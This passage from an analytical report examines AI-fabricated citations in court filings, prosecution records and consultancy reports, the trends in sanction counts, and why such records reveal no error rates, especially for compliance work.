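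- New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony in a murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Checking the citations would not have caught this error, because it concerned the facts of the case.

*Farris* is consistent with the audits of finished assistants, which found errors in products with full legal databases. Courts and bar associations are responding by requiring human review. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes a State Bar of California proposal for lawyers to verify that every authority they cite exists and is accurate, and a similar proposal in Texas.

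The number of new cases is now falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. At the same pace, the fourth quarter would end at about 200. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, and doesn't think the total is large "all things considered". Earlier counts had risen steeply. Liu and colleagues separately counted over 1,000 filings with fabricated citations and found more each year.

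Better models are a plausible cause of the decline, but lawyers may also be checking more carefully after so many sanctions, and the latest quarters may be incomplete because some decisions reach the database late. Errors may also be shifting from invented cases to real cases cited for points they don't support. As Verma's tests of wrong page numbers showed, these are much easier to miss than an invented case, which an opponent will notice as soon as they look it up.

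### Public bodies and consultancies

A case from England is closer to regulatory work, because the false citation first appeared in an internal record. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service decided to continue prosecuting a boy for something he had allegedly done at 11. Her written record cited *R v J*, a case that does not exist, three times. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed her decision six days later. The false citation came to light only after the service disclosed the record in October and the boy's lawyers read it. The Guardian understands that the citation came from an AI answer to an internet search.

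*CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that the Crown Prosecution Service cited a fictitious case to the High Court, and not for the first time. The court called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error had not changed the outcome. A false citation in a compliance file could survive a senior colleague's approval in the same way.

Consultancies have made similar errors in reports that clients pay for. In October 2025, Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee for a report to the Australian government on the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. An academic had found references to publications that don't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. The corrected version disclosed the use of GPT-4o and kept the same recommendations. In June 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI…* (Hale, 2026) reported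 that another large consultancy had published a report with many such errors.

In the English and Australian cases, the conclusion still held after the false sources were discovered. That limits the damage, but the false sources still matter because a reader who finds one invented authority has to check all the others before relying on any of the reasoning.

### What the counts leave out

None of these records gives an error rate, because nobody counts the documents that people prepared with AI and got right. A rising count doesn't even prove that the tools are getting worse. The number of recorded cases depends on how many documents people write with AI, how often those documents contain an invention, and how often someone discovers it and a court writes about it. The following figures are invented to show the effect:

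| | Documents written with AI | Share with an invention | Share of those recorded | Recorded cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10,000 | 5% | 20% | 100 |
| Second year | 40,000 | 2% | 25% | 200 |

The number of recorded cases doubles even though the error rate falls by more than half. By the same reasoning, the decline in 2026 could reflect fewer errors or errors that are harder to discover. This reasoning also applies to smaller lists, such as the UK tracker that reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

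The records can't be used to compare products either. By Vaquill's count, the database lists the tool only as "implied" or "unidentified" in 466 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers. Where it names a tool, ChatGPT or another GPT model appears about 57 times, Claude 14 times, and products sold to lawyers roughly 30 to 40 times. ChatGPT may lead because more people use it. Since the tool is usually unknown, the entries rarely show whether the model answered from memory or had sources.

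Court records are also a poor guide to errors in compliance work, because those errors are much less likely to be discovered. In litigation, an opponent has a strong reason to check every citation, and judges publish their decisions. A bank's internal memo has no opponent, an examiner may never read it, and the bank can correct a false citation without telling anyone. The small number of known cases from compliance departments is therefore no evidence that such errors are rare. A bank could estimate its own error rate by having a lawyer check every citation and deadline in a random sample of memos written with AI. Checking a sample written without AI would add the human baseline that public records lack.
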